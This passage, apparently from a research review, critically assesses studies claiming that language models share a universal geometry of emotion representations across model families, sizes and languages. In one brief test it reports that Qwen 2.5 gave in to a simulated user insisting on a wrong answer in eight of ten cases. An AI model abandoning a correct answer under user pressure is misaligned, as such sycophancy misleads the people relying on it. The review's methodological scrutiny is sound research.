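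Regression also needs a lot of data. A map from Gemma 2 2B to the 27B model has 10.6 million adjustable numbers, so it could fit 171 emotion vectors perfectly without capturing any real correspondence between the models. Regression is better suited to tasks with many examples. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), which isn't about emotion, fitted linear maps between the final activations of independently trained language models. A classifier built for one model kept most of its accuracy on another model's mapped activations.

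### Five families that agree

Jeong compared 12 models, the base and instruct versions from six families, using Spearman correlations between their similarity tables. Each table covers the 210 pairs formed by 20 emotions and *neutral*. Five families form a close group: Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), SmolLM2 (1.7B), Llama 3.2 (3B), Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 (8B).

| Comparison | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Instruct models from the five families, ten pairs | .74 to .92, average .83 |
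| Base and instruct versions of the same model, five families | .92 to .985 |
| Gemma-3 1B instruct with the five instruct models | .53 to .63 |
| Gemma-3 1B base with the other 11 models | .17 to .25 |

The highest figure in the first row, .92, is for the two Llama models, both from Meta. The other nine pairs average .82, and the lowest, .74, is for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The three families below 4 billion parameters agree with each other at .81 to .84, so the agreement isn't limited to larger models.

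As in the toy example, shared valence could account for much of this. Eight of Jeong's emotions are clearly pleasant and 11 are clearly unpleasant, leaving aside *neutral* and *reflective*. If two models gave every pair of emotions on the same side a higher cosine than every pair on opposite sides, and the order was otherwise random, their tables would have a Spearman correlation of about .75. Real models won't separate the two kinds of pair so cleanly, so valence probably contributes less than that. But a correlation of .74 doesn't show that two models share any finer structure, whereas .92 does.

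Correlating only the 55 pairs of unpleasant emotions would show whether the models agree on how fear, anger, guilt and gloom relate to each other. Jeong doesn't report this correlation but has released the tables.

Similarity also varies little from one pair of emotions to another in these models. In the five families, the cosines should average about −.05, with a standard deviation of only about .1, so most pairs are nearly at right angles. The models rank the pairs similarly even though many of the differences are small. These differences can't be random noise, which would vary from model to model, but they could partly reflect quirks of the passages, since all 12 models were given the same ones. Jeong mentions several passages per emotion in one place and "21 emotion-labeled passages" in another, which could mean only one per emotion.

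These correlations would be easier to interpret if we knew how closely copies of one model agree when trained from different random starting points. Jeong writes that correlations this high would be unusual even between such copies, but did not train or measure any. If the copies agreed at .85, an average of .83 between families would mean that the choice of architecture and training data hardly matters, whereas agreement of .98 between copies would mean that the families differ. The base and instruct versions of a model can't serve as the baseline, because each instruct model starts from the parameters of its base model.

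### Similar tables, different behaviour

Jeong also examined whether models that behave differently represent emotions differently. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 differed most on two tests from Jeong's own Model Temperament Index. In the first, a simulated user insists on a wrong answer for five turns after the model has answered a factual question correctly. Qwen gave in on eight of ten questions and Llama on two. The second measures how well a model follows instructions, such as writing exactly three sentences, using only tasks it is able to do. Llama scored .85 and Qwen .61. Yet their emotion tables correlate at .81, slightly below the average for the five families.

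Jeong concludes from this that the difference in behaviour arises outside the emotion representation. That may be right, but the result is weak evidence for it. Neither test is about emotion, so there was little reason to expect the emotion tables to differ. The second score averages six tasks for Qwen but eight for Llama, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. A better test would compare two models that respond differently to an angry or grieving user.

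A heading above the figure for this correlation gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁰, but Jeong rightly declines to give one in the text, because the 210 pairs involve only 21 categories and so aren't independent. A valid test would shuffle the emotion names in one table many times and compare the real correlation with the shuffled ones.

### The sixth family

Jeong excludes Gemma-3 1B from the claim of universality because its representation of emotions is "immature". The exclusion makes a large difference. With Gemma included, the similarity between emotion geometries ranges from .53 to .92 across the 15 pairs of instruct models, with an average of .75.

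The base version's similarity table is hard to trust because the model is extremely anisotropic and the calculations are unstable. This is a good reason not to count the base version against universality, but it also means the table can't be used to show that the model is immature.

Suppose the base model really arranged emotions as the others do, with a true correlation of .83. Noise in its table could reduce that to .2 only if two separate measurements of the model correlated at about .06. With enough passages for each emotion, Jeong could check this by building one table from half the passages and another from the rest. If the two tables agreed well, the model would really be different, unless some error affected both halves in the same way.

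The label "immature" also conflicts with Jeong's own figures. Jeong defines an immature representation as one with high anisotropy and a low spread of cosines, and writes that the base model has both. But the base model's spread is .33, the highest of all 12 models. The spread falls as models get larger, with a rank correlation of −.89. By Jeong's definition, larger models would therefore be less mature on this measure, but Jeong describes their emotions as more distinct.

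The exclusion also risks making Jeong's claim impossible to refute. Jeong writes that emotions end up in a similar arrangement under most training methods that produce a usable language model, but any model that disagrees could be called immature. One figure marks .7 as the "inclusion threshold", with every pair of the five families above it and every Gemma pair below. If a family had to agree with the others at .7 to be included, the agreement among the included families wouldn't support the claim. Jeong's anisotropy threshold of .95 doesn't depend on agreement, but Jeong applies it inconsistently, calling the instruct version borderline at .98.

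The instruct version's correlations with the other families are too high to dismiss as noise. An informal experiment averaged this model's activations halfway up the network on stories about 12 emotions, with two stories for each. The first principal component accounted for 36 percent of the variance and separated happy from sad, while the second accounted for 19 percent and separated excited from calm. All 12 emotions fell in the expected quarter of Russell's plane. This is weak evidence, because the experiment used so few stories and made no comparison to human ratings. Still, it suggests that the instruct model has recognisable valence and arousal axes, and that it may differ from other families mainly in the details or in how well Jeong's method works on it.

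Jeong also hypothesises that instruction training reorganises a model's emotions only if they aren't yet organised, since Gemma-3 1B is the only model whose base and instruct tables differ much. This hypothesis depends on the same doubtful measurement of the base model. Gemma-3 1B is also the smallest model and the only one from Google, so the difference could come from its size or from how Google trained it. Adding Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B would help separate these two explanations.

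### Predicting held-out emotions in Gemma 2

Google's earlier Gemma 2 models agree with each other far more closely. Hollowell used Procrustes alignment to compare every pair of his six models. When he aligned the 2B base model with the 27B base model, every held-out emotion from the 2B model landed nearest its own counterpart in the 27B model. Guessing would pick the right counterpart once in 171 tries.

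Across all 15 pairs of models, only one prediction missed, in the map from the 2B instruct model to the 9B base model. Reversing the direction of the maps added one more miss. Between the 2B and 27B base models, the typical predicted vector had a cosine of .97 with the real one. Hollowell shuffled the emotion labels 10,000 times and refitted this map each time, and no shuffled version did as well.

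The test could have been too easy in two ways. First, many of the emotions have near-synonyms, so a map fitted to *frightened* might already show where *afraid* belongs. Hollowell therefore sorted the emotions into ten groups of similar ones and held out a whole group at a time. Every emotion still landed nearest its own vector. Second, the vectors add up to zero, so the ones used for fitting contain some information about the rest. When he recalculated the average without the held-out emotions, the typical cosine changed by only .001.

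The plane of PC1 and PC2 also barely changes from one model to another. In nine comparisons of models that differed in either size or tuning, the best alignment never needed a rotation of more than 2.2 degrees. The remaining mismatch ranged from .005 to .049, where 0 is a perfect fit. By the usual definition of this score, the toy models would get .36. Most of the nine mismatches were larger than resampling the stories would produce, so the positions of individual emotions do differ slightly between models.

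The groups of similar emotions were less stable. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, groupings from different models scored between .53 and .81. Repeating the procedure on the same model from a different random start gave only .66 to .72, so the boundaries between groups are vague within each model. This fits gradual differences between emotions better than a few distinct clusters.

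The results don't show that independently trained models agree. All six models share a tokenizer and training data, and they come from only three rounds of pretraining, because each instruct model starts from a base model. Even those three rounds are related, because Google trained only the 27B model from scratch and trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to reproduce a larger one's predictions. All six models also processed the same stories, and a simple word count retrieves most emotions when the two sides of the test use stories on different topics.

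However, Hollowell's figures suggest that Jeong's may understate the agreement between families. In Hollowell, the similarity tables of base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 correlate at about .98 or higher on average, while the same comparison in Jeong's five families gives .92 to .985. The models and the type of correlation differ, but Hollowell also used 1,200 stories per emotion and averaged over many tokens, which should reduce noise. Noise in Jeong's tables would lower every correlation, including those between families.

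Hollowell recommends repeating the transfer test in a second model family and fitting maps between the two. Jeong's released vectors already allow a small version of this across six families. However, they cover only 21 categories and are mostly at right angles to each other, so the other vectors would provide little information about a held-out one.

### Valence at different depths

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* compares Google's Gemma-4-E4B with Apertus-8B, which comes from a different developer and has openly published training data. Each model wrote nine stories for each of 171 emotions, and the researchers extracted vectors from both models on both sets of stories, at nearly every layer. This design separates the effect of the model from the effect of the stories.

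The two models match human valence ratings about equally well at their best layers, but those layers are at very different depths. In Apertus, the correlation between PC1 and the ratings stays near zero through the first half of the network, then rises above .60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaks at layer 13 or 16 of 42, depending on the stories. On the stories Apertus wrote, Gemma's correlation falls to near zero by layer 18 and recovers to only about .2 in the final layers. Reading both models at the usual two-thirds depth would show a clear valence axis in Apertus but hardly any in Gemma.

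The sudden fall in Gemma may mean that valence moves from PC1 to a later component, rather than that the information disappears. Any two of Gemma's layers scored at least .73 out of 1 on centred kernel alignment, which, like a correlation of similarity tables, ignores rotation. The overall arrangement therefore changes only gradually. The researchers conclude that the information is preserved, but they correlated only the first two components with ratings. To confirm it, they would need to look for valence across more components.

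They also compare the two models' emotion vectors only with human ratings, never with each other. Two sets of scores that correlate with the same ratings at .83 and .76 could correlate with each other at anything from .27 to .99. The models could therefore match almost perfectly, or share little beyond a rough order from unpleasant to pleasant. A held-out Procrustes test between Gemma at layer 16 and Apertus at layer 31, the layers where these correlations peak on the same stories, would show which is closer to the truth.

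### What changes with model size

Zhang and Zhong studied seven Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. According to Hollowell, their probes distinguished emotions better in the larger models, whereas his own classifier did about equally well at every size of Gemma 2.

Both results could be right, because the improvement might come mostly from models below about 2 billion parameters, which Hollowell didn't test. The type of text may matter too, since Reddit comments are often ambiguous or sarcastic, while Hollowell's stories were written to convey a single emotion. Zhang and Zhong's probes were also small neural networks, which could combine activations in ways that Hollowell's classifier could not, since it just picks the emotion with the nearest average.

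A larger model could separate emotions more reliably than a small one while keeping the same emotions close together, so Zhang and Zhong's decoding results don't show whether small and large models share a geometry.

A single direction also can't show whether models arrange emotions in the same way. *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), as described by Hollowell, extracted a direction for pain from 25 models, including all six versions of Gemma 2 and some from the Qwen 2.5 family. In every model, a painful sentence scored higher on this direction than a matched control in at least 87 percent of comparisons, and models with 2 billion parameters did about as well as those with 72 billion. The paper covers more models than any of the studies of emotion geometry, but its result would be the same if the relation of pain to fear or grief differed between models.

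## How much of the agreement comes from shared text and shared words

Two models can arrange emotions alike without either having learned anything general about emotion. In most comparisons so far, every model processed the same stories or passages, so the agreement could be an artifact of the experiments. The models also learned from overlapping collections of web text, so the agreement could reflect what those collections happen to contain. It could also come from word patterns common in English, where *funeral* tends to appear near *wept*, in which case any model that learned English well should arrange emotions similarly.

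Significance tests can't distinguish between these explanations. Hollowell's test shuffled the emotion labels, which broke every link between the two models' vectors, including any created by the shared stories. The test therefore rules out chance but doesn't identify the source of the agreement.

### Emotion vectors without any layers

To test how much the words alone contribute, Hollowell averaged the tokens' fixed embedding-table vectors over each story. Neither word order nor context can affect the result.

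Suppose the table gives *laughed* the number 2, *wept* −2 and every other word 0. Suppose also that stories about joy contain *laughed* three times and *wept* once in every 100 words, and stories about grief contain the reverse. The averages are then .04 for joy and −.04 for grief. The two emotions get opposite signs even though no story names an emotion and none of the model's layers has run.

The table gives the range across the six Gemma 2 models.

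| Measure | Embedding table | Two thirds of the way up |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 with valence ratings | .48 to .51 | .71 to .78 |
| PC2 with arousal ratings | .13 to .18 | .36 to .67 |
| Typical cosine after mapping one model onto another | .94 to .96 | .97 to .98 |

The valence correlation was significant at the embedding table in every model, but the arousal correlation was not significant in any. The Warriner and NRC-VAD ratings gave the same result. PC1 shares about a quarter of its variance with the valence ratings at the embedding table and more than half at the later layer. Words alone therefore give a rough order from unpleasant to pleasant, and the model's layers bring that order considerably closer to the human ratings.

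Without the cleaning step, the valence correlation almost disappears in the 2B instruct and 9B models, as it does in the 2B base model, but it still reaches .38 in the 27B models. Hollowell suggests that general properties of the tokens may take up a smaller share of the larger table, but he didn't test this.

Other parts of the geometry also appear at this stage. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* reports that in the 27B base model, *afraid* and *scared* have a cosine of .96 at the table and .99 at layer 31. The full set of emotion similarities at the table matches the set at layer 31 at .88, where 1 means identical. The average match for the first twelve layers is about the same.

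The table vectors also passed the transfer test. Hollowell fitted maps in both directions between every pair of models. In all 30 fits, every held-out emotion mapped closest to its own counterpart. He concludes that the models share this arrangement before the first layer runs.

The agreement may simply come from the six models sharing a tokenizer and processing the same stories. Each emotion's table vector is a weighted sum of token vectors, and the weights depend only on how often each token occurs in the stories, so they are the same in all six models. Even if the token vectors in two tables were random lists of 2,304 numbers, the cosines between emotion vectors would typically agree to within a few hundredths across the tables. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the cosines between their weighted sums depend mostly on the weights. Repeating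 the analysis with random token vectors would show how much the trained tables contribute to the transfer and to the valence correlation.

### Counting the words in the stories

In another control, the two models processed different stories. Hollowell divided the 100 story topics into two sets of 50, built one model's vectors from the first set and the other model's from the second, and repeated the transfer test. He also matched emotions across the two sets without a language model, using a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and ignores word order. This method needs no fitted map because both sets of stories use the same vocabulary.

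| What he compared | Stories on the two sides | Emotions matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A model with itself | Random halves | 94.7 to 97.1% |
| Two models | Random halves | 92.4 to 96.5% |
| A model with itself | Different topics | 87.7 to 92.4% |
| Two models | Different topics | 87.1 to 91.8% |
| Word counts, no model | Different topics | 87.7 and 88.3% |

Guessing would produce a match 0.6 percent of the time. Judging by the middle of each range, changing the topics lowers the match rate by five or six percentage points, and changing the model lowers it by about one. Within this family, the stories matter more than the model, and word counts do nearly as well as either. Hollowell tried only one division of the topics, so the small differences between rows mean little.

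Removing single-word emotion names left the word-count score unchanged, which fits the earlier check of 300 stories, where none named its own emotion. Other words must indicate the emotion, and descriptions of the body are a likely source. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* lists the 20 passages in ordinary documents that most strongly activate each of 16 fear-related vectors. Across these 320 entries, activation peaks at only 72 different places, and the paper compares the whole group of vectors to "a single racing-heart detector."

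Given this result, matching emotions between two models can't show that they share more than a sensitivity to vocabulary. The models may still do more than count words, since two methods can reach 88 percent in different ways. To test this, one could build a similarity table from the word counts, use it to predict each model's table, and check whether the models still agree on what it fails to predict. If they did, they would share something beyond the vocabulary of the stories.

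### One writer for every story

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all 205,200 stories, so a stock phrase it uses for jealousy would appear in both sets of topics and help every method in the table. Claude's emotion vectors also came from stories that Claude wrote, so some of the resemblance between Claude and Gemma may reflect how Claude writes about emotions. One possible example is PC1's share of the variance, which is about 27 percent in both Claude and the 27B base model.

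Hollowell gave every model stories by the same writer because, if each model had written its own, differences in the writing would have been mixed up with differences in how the models represent emotions. This design works well for testing whether Gemma represents Claude's stories as Claude does, but poorly for testing whether the geometry is universal. He proposes also giving the same models stories written by another language model or by people. The arousal axis seems the most likely to change, because its strength in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* depended heavily on which model had written the stories.

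### Valence in word vectors

Studies that use no stories avoid this problem. In 2016, Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury examined word vectors from skip-gram, a small network that learns one fixed vector per word by predicting the words around it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* recounts that they found valence, but not arousal, among the leading principal components of these vectors. The same is true of Gemma 2's embedding table.

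The information may still be present even though the component is missing. A year later, Hollis, Westbury and Lefsrud fitted a model that predicted human affect ratings from the same kind of vectors. Hollowell correlated only PC2 with the arousal ratings in Gemma's table, so a similar fit might find arousal there.

Kozlowski and colleagues also used no stories when they found Osgood-like factors in Gemma 3's embedding table. For each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *awful*, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, and averaged the differences to get one direction. A word's position on the scale is the cosine between its vector and that direction. The calculation uses only the model's parameters, so shared test stories can't explain the match with human ratings, though shared training text still can. The results for Llama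 3 and Qwen 2.5 were similar but somewhat weaker.

When Kozlowski and colleagues transformed the vectors to remove the overlap between directions, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 percent. The overlap therefore seems to contribute to the match with human judgment. It also affects what the model writes. Moving the vector for *winter* towards *beautiful* made the model more likely to associate winter with kindness than with cruelty. Side effects like this were larger when the two directions were more closely aligned.

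Fixed word vectors don't always match people well. *Mapping 99 emotion terms with GPT4 prompting reveals nuanced semantic conceptual structure* (Han and Watanabe, 2026) compared them with OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants saw three emotion words at a time and placed them on a grid, with similar words closer together. GPT-4 did the same task from written instructions (National Institute for Basic Biology, *Asking AI to Draw a “Map of Emotions”*, 2026).

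Both GPT-4 and the 89 human participants divided six basic emotions into two groups, with joy and surprise in one and anger, fear, disgust and sadness in the other. The word vectors grouped joy with anger, possibly because they reflect which words can fill the same place in a sentence. For example, both "joy" and "anger" can follow "overcome with".

The difference between GPT-4 and the word vectors shrank when Han and Watanabe used 99 words. Both divided the words into two groups that differed in pleasure and dominance, although GPT-4 separated the groups more clearly. Arousal appeared only as a finer distinction within each group. People did only the six-word task, so the study can't show which 99-word map is closer to human judgment. Comparing all 99 words would have meant judging 4,851 pairs.

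The comparison also mixes the effect of seeing words in context rather than alone with a difference in method. GPT-4 answered a question about similarity, and it may have learned from psychology texts which emotions belong together. Its answers don't show how its activations are arranged.

### What the layers add

Arousal is the main evidence that the layers build some of the geometry, because PC2 barely tracks arousal in the embedding table. The other features that *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* compares are already substantial there, and the paper concludes that "the network has to build arousal for itself."

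That may be too strong, because arousal can lie partly on PC3. At layer 26 of the 27B base model, PC2 alone correlates with arousal at .41, while PC2 and PC3 together predict it at .71. If arousal at the table lies mainly on PC3, the layers partly rearrange information that was already there.

Scrambling the words within each story before running the model would help show whether the arousal axis depends on which words occur or on what the sentences mean. If it depends on which words occur, it should survive the scrambling. If it disappeared, a further check would be needed, such as testing whether valence survives, because scrambled text might simply disrupt the model.

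Sofroniew and colleagues provide more direct evidence that emotion vectors respond to meaning, in an experiment described in The Decoder's press report *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. A user tells Claude that they have taken some Tylenol and asks whether to take more. As the dose rises from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, activation increases along the *afraid* vector and decreases along the *calm* vector.

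Emotion words can't explain the change, because only the number is different. The best explanation is that the model combines the number with what it has learned about the drug. The vector might instead respond to large numbers in general, but testing sentences in which a larger number is good news, such as a bank balance, could rule that out.

In another example from the report, a user wrote that everything was terrible, and the vector for *loving* became active before Claude's sympathetic reply. A count of pleasant and unpleasant words would have suggested a negative emotion instead.

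Both examples come from a large commercial model. Researchers could repeat the dose test on Gemma 2 with Hollowell's released vectors, ideally at all three sizes. A failure in the 2B model would be hard to interpret, since the model might represent fear well but lack information about which doses are dangerous.

Even a success wouldn't show that the geometry comes from anything other than text, because Claude learned from text that overdoses are dangerous and that people fear them. The Decoder reports a similar explanation from Anthropic's researchers, who say that a model has to connect situations with emotions, and emotions with behaviour, to predict what an angry customer or a guilty character will write next. On this account, the model learns more than the valence of single words, but it still learns it from what people wrote.

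### The world, language or training data

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a more general explanation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learned from different data for different tasks. If this is true of emotions, models agree because the emotional lives of the people who wrote the text have a common structure.

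Part of Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing image models with language models. They took captioned pictures, found each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model and each caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and measured how many neighbours the two had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models, but the highest score was only about .16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

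They also used colour as an example. Arranging colours by how often they occur together in photographs gives a layout that resembles human colour perception, and language models arrange colour words in a similar way. Because photographs and text are different sources, this agreement is evidence that both arrangements reflect something outside language.

The small models in this literature learned about emotions from text and have no such second source. A closer parallel would be a model trained on faces, voices and behaviour without captions or speech. Colour may also be a favourable case, because Jackson and colleagues found that languages group colour concepts much more consistently than emotion concepts. Whatever lies behind emotion words therefore seems to constrain them less.

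The hypothesis also assumes that there is an emotional reality for text to reflect. Basic-emotion theorists would accept this, because they think emotions are evolved mechanisms that exist regardless of what people write about them. Barrett argues that the way people talk about emotions helps form their emotion concepts. If she is right, language and reality are harder to separate for anger than for the color red.

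In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues tested the hypothesis using only text. They translated vectors from one text model into the space of another without any matched examples. This is more demanding than Hollowell's transfer test, where the map is fitted to about 137 emotions with known counterparts. But models trained on similar text could pass either test even if their shared structure doesn't reflect the world.

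In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores can rise simply because networks get larger. When they corrected for this with shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. This result favours Hollowell's nearest-match test over a single score comparing two whole similarity tables. But shared stories can also make two models agree about neighbours, and that test doesn't solve this problem.

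The three explanations predict different results. If the world produces the geometry, models that learn about emotions without language should also develop it. If language produces it, models trained on separate collections of text should still agree. If particular training data produce it, changing those data should change the geometry. Comparing more models trained on similar web text won't distinguish between these explanations.

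The structure would still be real even if it came from patterns of word use. Researchers can measure it, and the experiment with *winter* shows that structure in the embedding table can affect what a model writes. Patterns of word use also contain information about people. For example, *funeral* occurs near *wept* partly because people weep at funerals.

If word counts reproduced most of the arrangement, "universal" would have a different meaning. The shared structure would be a pattern in English writing that any good statistical summary of that writing would record, neural network or not. We would then learn little about neural networks or emotion itself by finding the pattern in another model. The claim could still extend beyond English, but only if the same pattern appeared in writing in other languages.

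## Whether the structure holds across languages, cultures and kinds of text

If a model's arrangement of emotions depended only on English word use, it should weaken when the model reads Hindi stories or German plays. Reichman, Avsian and Heck ran a test of this kind in *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) and concluded that language models have a "universal emotional subspace," but the paper's tables support a narrower conclusion.

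### One subspace and eight datasets

Reichman and colleagues defined the subspace using a synthetic dataset with several emotional rewrites of the same neutral sentences. Its nine categories are happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust, surprise, envy, excitement and neutral. They averaged each model's activations over the tokens of each sentence and applied singular value decomposition. For some tests they kept the top 50 directions. This method can only find a flat space, although they also call the result a manifold.

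*Emotions Where Art Thou* then gives the models human-written text from eight datasets. Four contain English: Reddit comments, news headlines and two sets of tweets, one of which also includes Spanish. The others are German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Hindi short stories, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, and French news and encyclopedia articles for children. The abstract counts five languages, but with English there are six. The models are the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, plus Ministral 8B, which has no base version.

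To compare the human-written texts with the synthetic ones, the researchers calculated the cosine between each emotion's average activations in the two. They also compared distances using two measures, Stress-2 and average stretch. Stress-2 is the sum of the squared differences between matching distances, divided by the sum of the squared distances, so a perfect match scores 0. Average stretch is the mean ratio between matching distances, ideally 1. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the emotion labels. Each cell below gives the result for English, then for the other languages.

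| Model | Cosine of averages | Stress-2 | Average stretch | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | .84 / .84 | .15 / .18 | 0.97 / 0.96 | .47 / .40 |
| Llama 3.1 instruct | .93 / .94 | .22 / .22 | 0.78 / 1.01 | .40 / .45 |
| OLMo 2 base | .88 / .83 | .59 / .61 | 1.46 / 1.35 | .42 / .45 |
| OLMo 2 instruct | .90 / .89 | .32 / .43 | severe in 47% / 51% of layers | .47 / .45 |
| Ministral | .94 / .93 | .21 / .24 | 1.11 / 1.18 | .39 / .45 |

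The figures for English and the other languages are close in most rows, but all the German texts are plays and all the Hindi texts are stories, so the table can't separate language from genre. The English and Spanish tweets allow a cleaner comparison. Their stress-2 scores differ by at most .02 in four of the five models and by .07 in Ministral. In Llama 3.1 instruct, the scores range from .17 to .36 among the English datasets alone, and the highest is for news headlines, which average only six words per sentence. The kind of text seems to matter more than the language, at least for these two European languages.

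### How averages can agree while distances don't

Suppose that a model represents each text with two numbers. The first is always 10, whatever the emotion, and the second depends on the emotion:

| Emotion | Synthetic text | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | (10, 2) | (10, 1) |
| Fear | (10, −2) | (10, −3) |
| Anger | (10, −3) | (10, −1) |

Each emotion in the synthetic text has a cosine of at least .98 with the same emotion in the human-written text. Mismatched emotions can also have high cosines, such as .88 between synthetic joy and human-written fear. But fear and anger are twice as far apart in the human-written text as in the synthetic text, while joy and anger are less than half as far apart. Stress-2 is .24 and the average stretch is 1.13, similar to Ministral's scores.

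Reichman and colleagues describe taking cosines between the averages themselves and don't mention subtracting an overall mean first. If they didn't, features shared by all the texts could account for much of the .83 to .94 similarity. Cosines between mismatched emotions would show how much, but the tables only compare matching emotions.

Removing the shared part wouldn't guarantee that the distances match either. A cosine of .84 corresponds to an angle of 33 degrees. If two emotions are 40 degrees apart in the synthetic text and each can shift by 33 degrees, they could coincide in the human-written text or end up 106 degrees apart.

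Stress and stretch should detect this kind of warping, but Reichman and colleagues calculated them from pairs of texts that express the same emotion. The geometry of emotions depends on the distances between different emotions. A low score could mean that texts expressing fear are spread out similarly in German plays and synthetic sentences, even if fear is much closer to anger in one than in the other.

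The average stretch also leaves out the worst cases. When a dataset's distortion in a model exceeded a threshold, the researchers reported the share of badly distorted layers instead of the score. This happened with every dataset in OLMo 2 instruct, where the share ranged from 34 percent of layers for the French articles to 78 percent for the Hindi stories. In Llama 3.1 instruct, the near-perfect average of 1.01 for other languages covers only the Spanish, Hindi and French texts. It excludes the German and Italian texts, which were badly distorted in 71 and 46 percent of layers.

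As a control, Reichman and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 instruct on school mathematics problems, which should have little emotional structure. The average stretch was 29, far from the ideal of 1, and they take this as evidence that their alignment scores depend on emotion. But stress-2 was only .28, lower than for the English headlines or the German plays. The stretch of 29 is hard to compare with that of the emotional datasets that exceeded the threshold, because the paper doesn't give their values.

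### What the regression and the probes add

Reichman and colleagues also fitted a linear map from human-written to synthetic text. They paired sentences with the same emotion label and chose the map with the smallest squared error. They don't describe testing it on held-out sentences, and an unrestricted linear map between Llama's 4,096-dimensional activations can usually fit up to 4,096 pairs exactly.

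The errors average 1.81 for both English and the other languages in Llama's base model, and about 0.9 for both in the instruct version. We can't tell whether the fit is good without knowing the variance of the activations, and the error could be lower after tuning only because the activations are smaller. A better test would fit the map on some emotions and predict the others, as Hollowell did for Gemma 2.

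The probes are better evidence that emotional information is present. Their average accuracies range from .39 to .47, well above the .11 expected from guessing among nine equally common labels. But the datasets don't all use the same labels. GoEmotions, the Reddit dataset, has 28 categories, so random guessing would give an accuracy of only .04, while always choosing the most common category could do much better. The paper doesn't report how many labels it used for each dataset or how common each label was, so we can't tell how far above chance each result is.

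One set of scores also looks like an error. On the English and Spanish tweets from EmoEvent, the probes scored .11 in four of the five models, with a spread of only .01. That is about the rate expected from guessing among nine labels. In the fifth model, the base version of Llama, they scored .55 and .50 on the same tweets. A problem with the labels or the code seems more likely than the other four models having no emotional information at all. Without these tweets, the four models' average accuracy would be .51 to .56.

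The paper says its probes use activations inside the synthetic subspace, but the accuracies in its main table match the detailed results for the full activation space. Inside the 50-dimensional subspace, average accuracies are .34 to .39, which is still most of the full-space accuracy from a small fraction of the dimensions. The comparison needs a control, such as 50 leading directions from varied neutral sentences, because those might preserve nearly as much accuracy.

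The interpretation also depends on the probes' training data. If a probe trained on synthetic English sentences could identify sadness in Hindi, that would show that sadness lies in a similar direction in both, whereas training on some of the Hindi stories and testing on the rest could show only that the subspace contains information about sadness in Hindi. The description of the method is consistent with either, although according to the conclusion the probes generalise from one domain to another.

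Reichman and colleagues claim that emotions have a consistent directional organisation, but not that the distances between them stay the same. They also restrict universality to languages and styles that are reasonably common in a model's training data, and report somewhat higher distortion for German drama and Hindi. Rarity in the training data doesn't explain the distortion in every model, however. In Llama's base version, the Hindi stories and one set of English tweets both have a distortion score (stress-2) of .17, and the French articles have the highest score, .19.

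### Four components that all separate fear from happiness

Reichman and colleagues named the leading components by looking at which emotions lie at each end. They suggest that the components are, in order, valence, dominance, approach or avoidance, and arousal.

| Component | One end | Other end | Suggested meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | happy, surprise, excitement | anger, fear | valence |
| PC2 | fear, sadness | happy, surprise | dominance |
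| PC3 | excitement, happy, envy | anger, fear | approach or avoidance |
| PC4 | surprise, fear | happy, neutral | arousal |

Fear and happiness are at opposite ends of all four components, so valence might correlate with several of them even though the components are perpendicular. The calculation makes positions along the components uncorrelated across individual sentences, but not across the nine averages. The third component's name is also doubtful, because anger is at the avoidance end and angry people often confront whatever angered them.

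If the components are named correctly, dominance comes before arousal, as potency does in Fontaine et al.'s results. But Reichman and colleagues didn't compare the components with human ratings, and they describe the resemblance as inexact. Nine categories would be a small sample for such a comparison, so it would be better to start with the longer GoEmotions list.

The order of emotions along the first three components is fairly stable. Between layers of Llama's base model, the average rank correlations are .87, .83 and .80. Between this model and the other four, the correlations range from .73 to .86. On the first component, Llama's instruct version correlates slightly less with the base model (.73) than OLMo 2 or Ministral does (.74 to .76), so the measure is probably too coarse to show which models are most alike. Hollowell notes that the comparison of base and instruct models has no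 significance test. Reichman and colleagues say that the models use different internal coordinates, which only complex transformations can align.

Reichman and colleagues also measured how well single neurons distinguish each emotion from the rest. In Llama's base model, an average of 75 percent of the neurons in a layer scored above .9 for a basic emotion, where chance is .5. The share was 98 percent for sadness and 48 percent for fear. They conclude that emotion is spread throughout the network rather than confined to a few specialised neurons. However, they scored each neuron by its highest activation in a text, which tends to be higher in longer texts. If texts about one emotion were longer than the rest, many neurons would appear to detect that emotion.

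### English and Chinese in the same model

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, compared English and Chinese in the instruct versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They started with 26 of Cowen and Keltner's 27 emotion categories and data on which words people associate with each emotion. For each category, they chose up to ten words that a sparse autoencoder represented most like the emotion's name. All the features those words activated went into that language's "emotion space".

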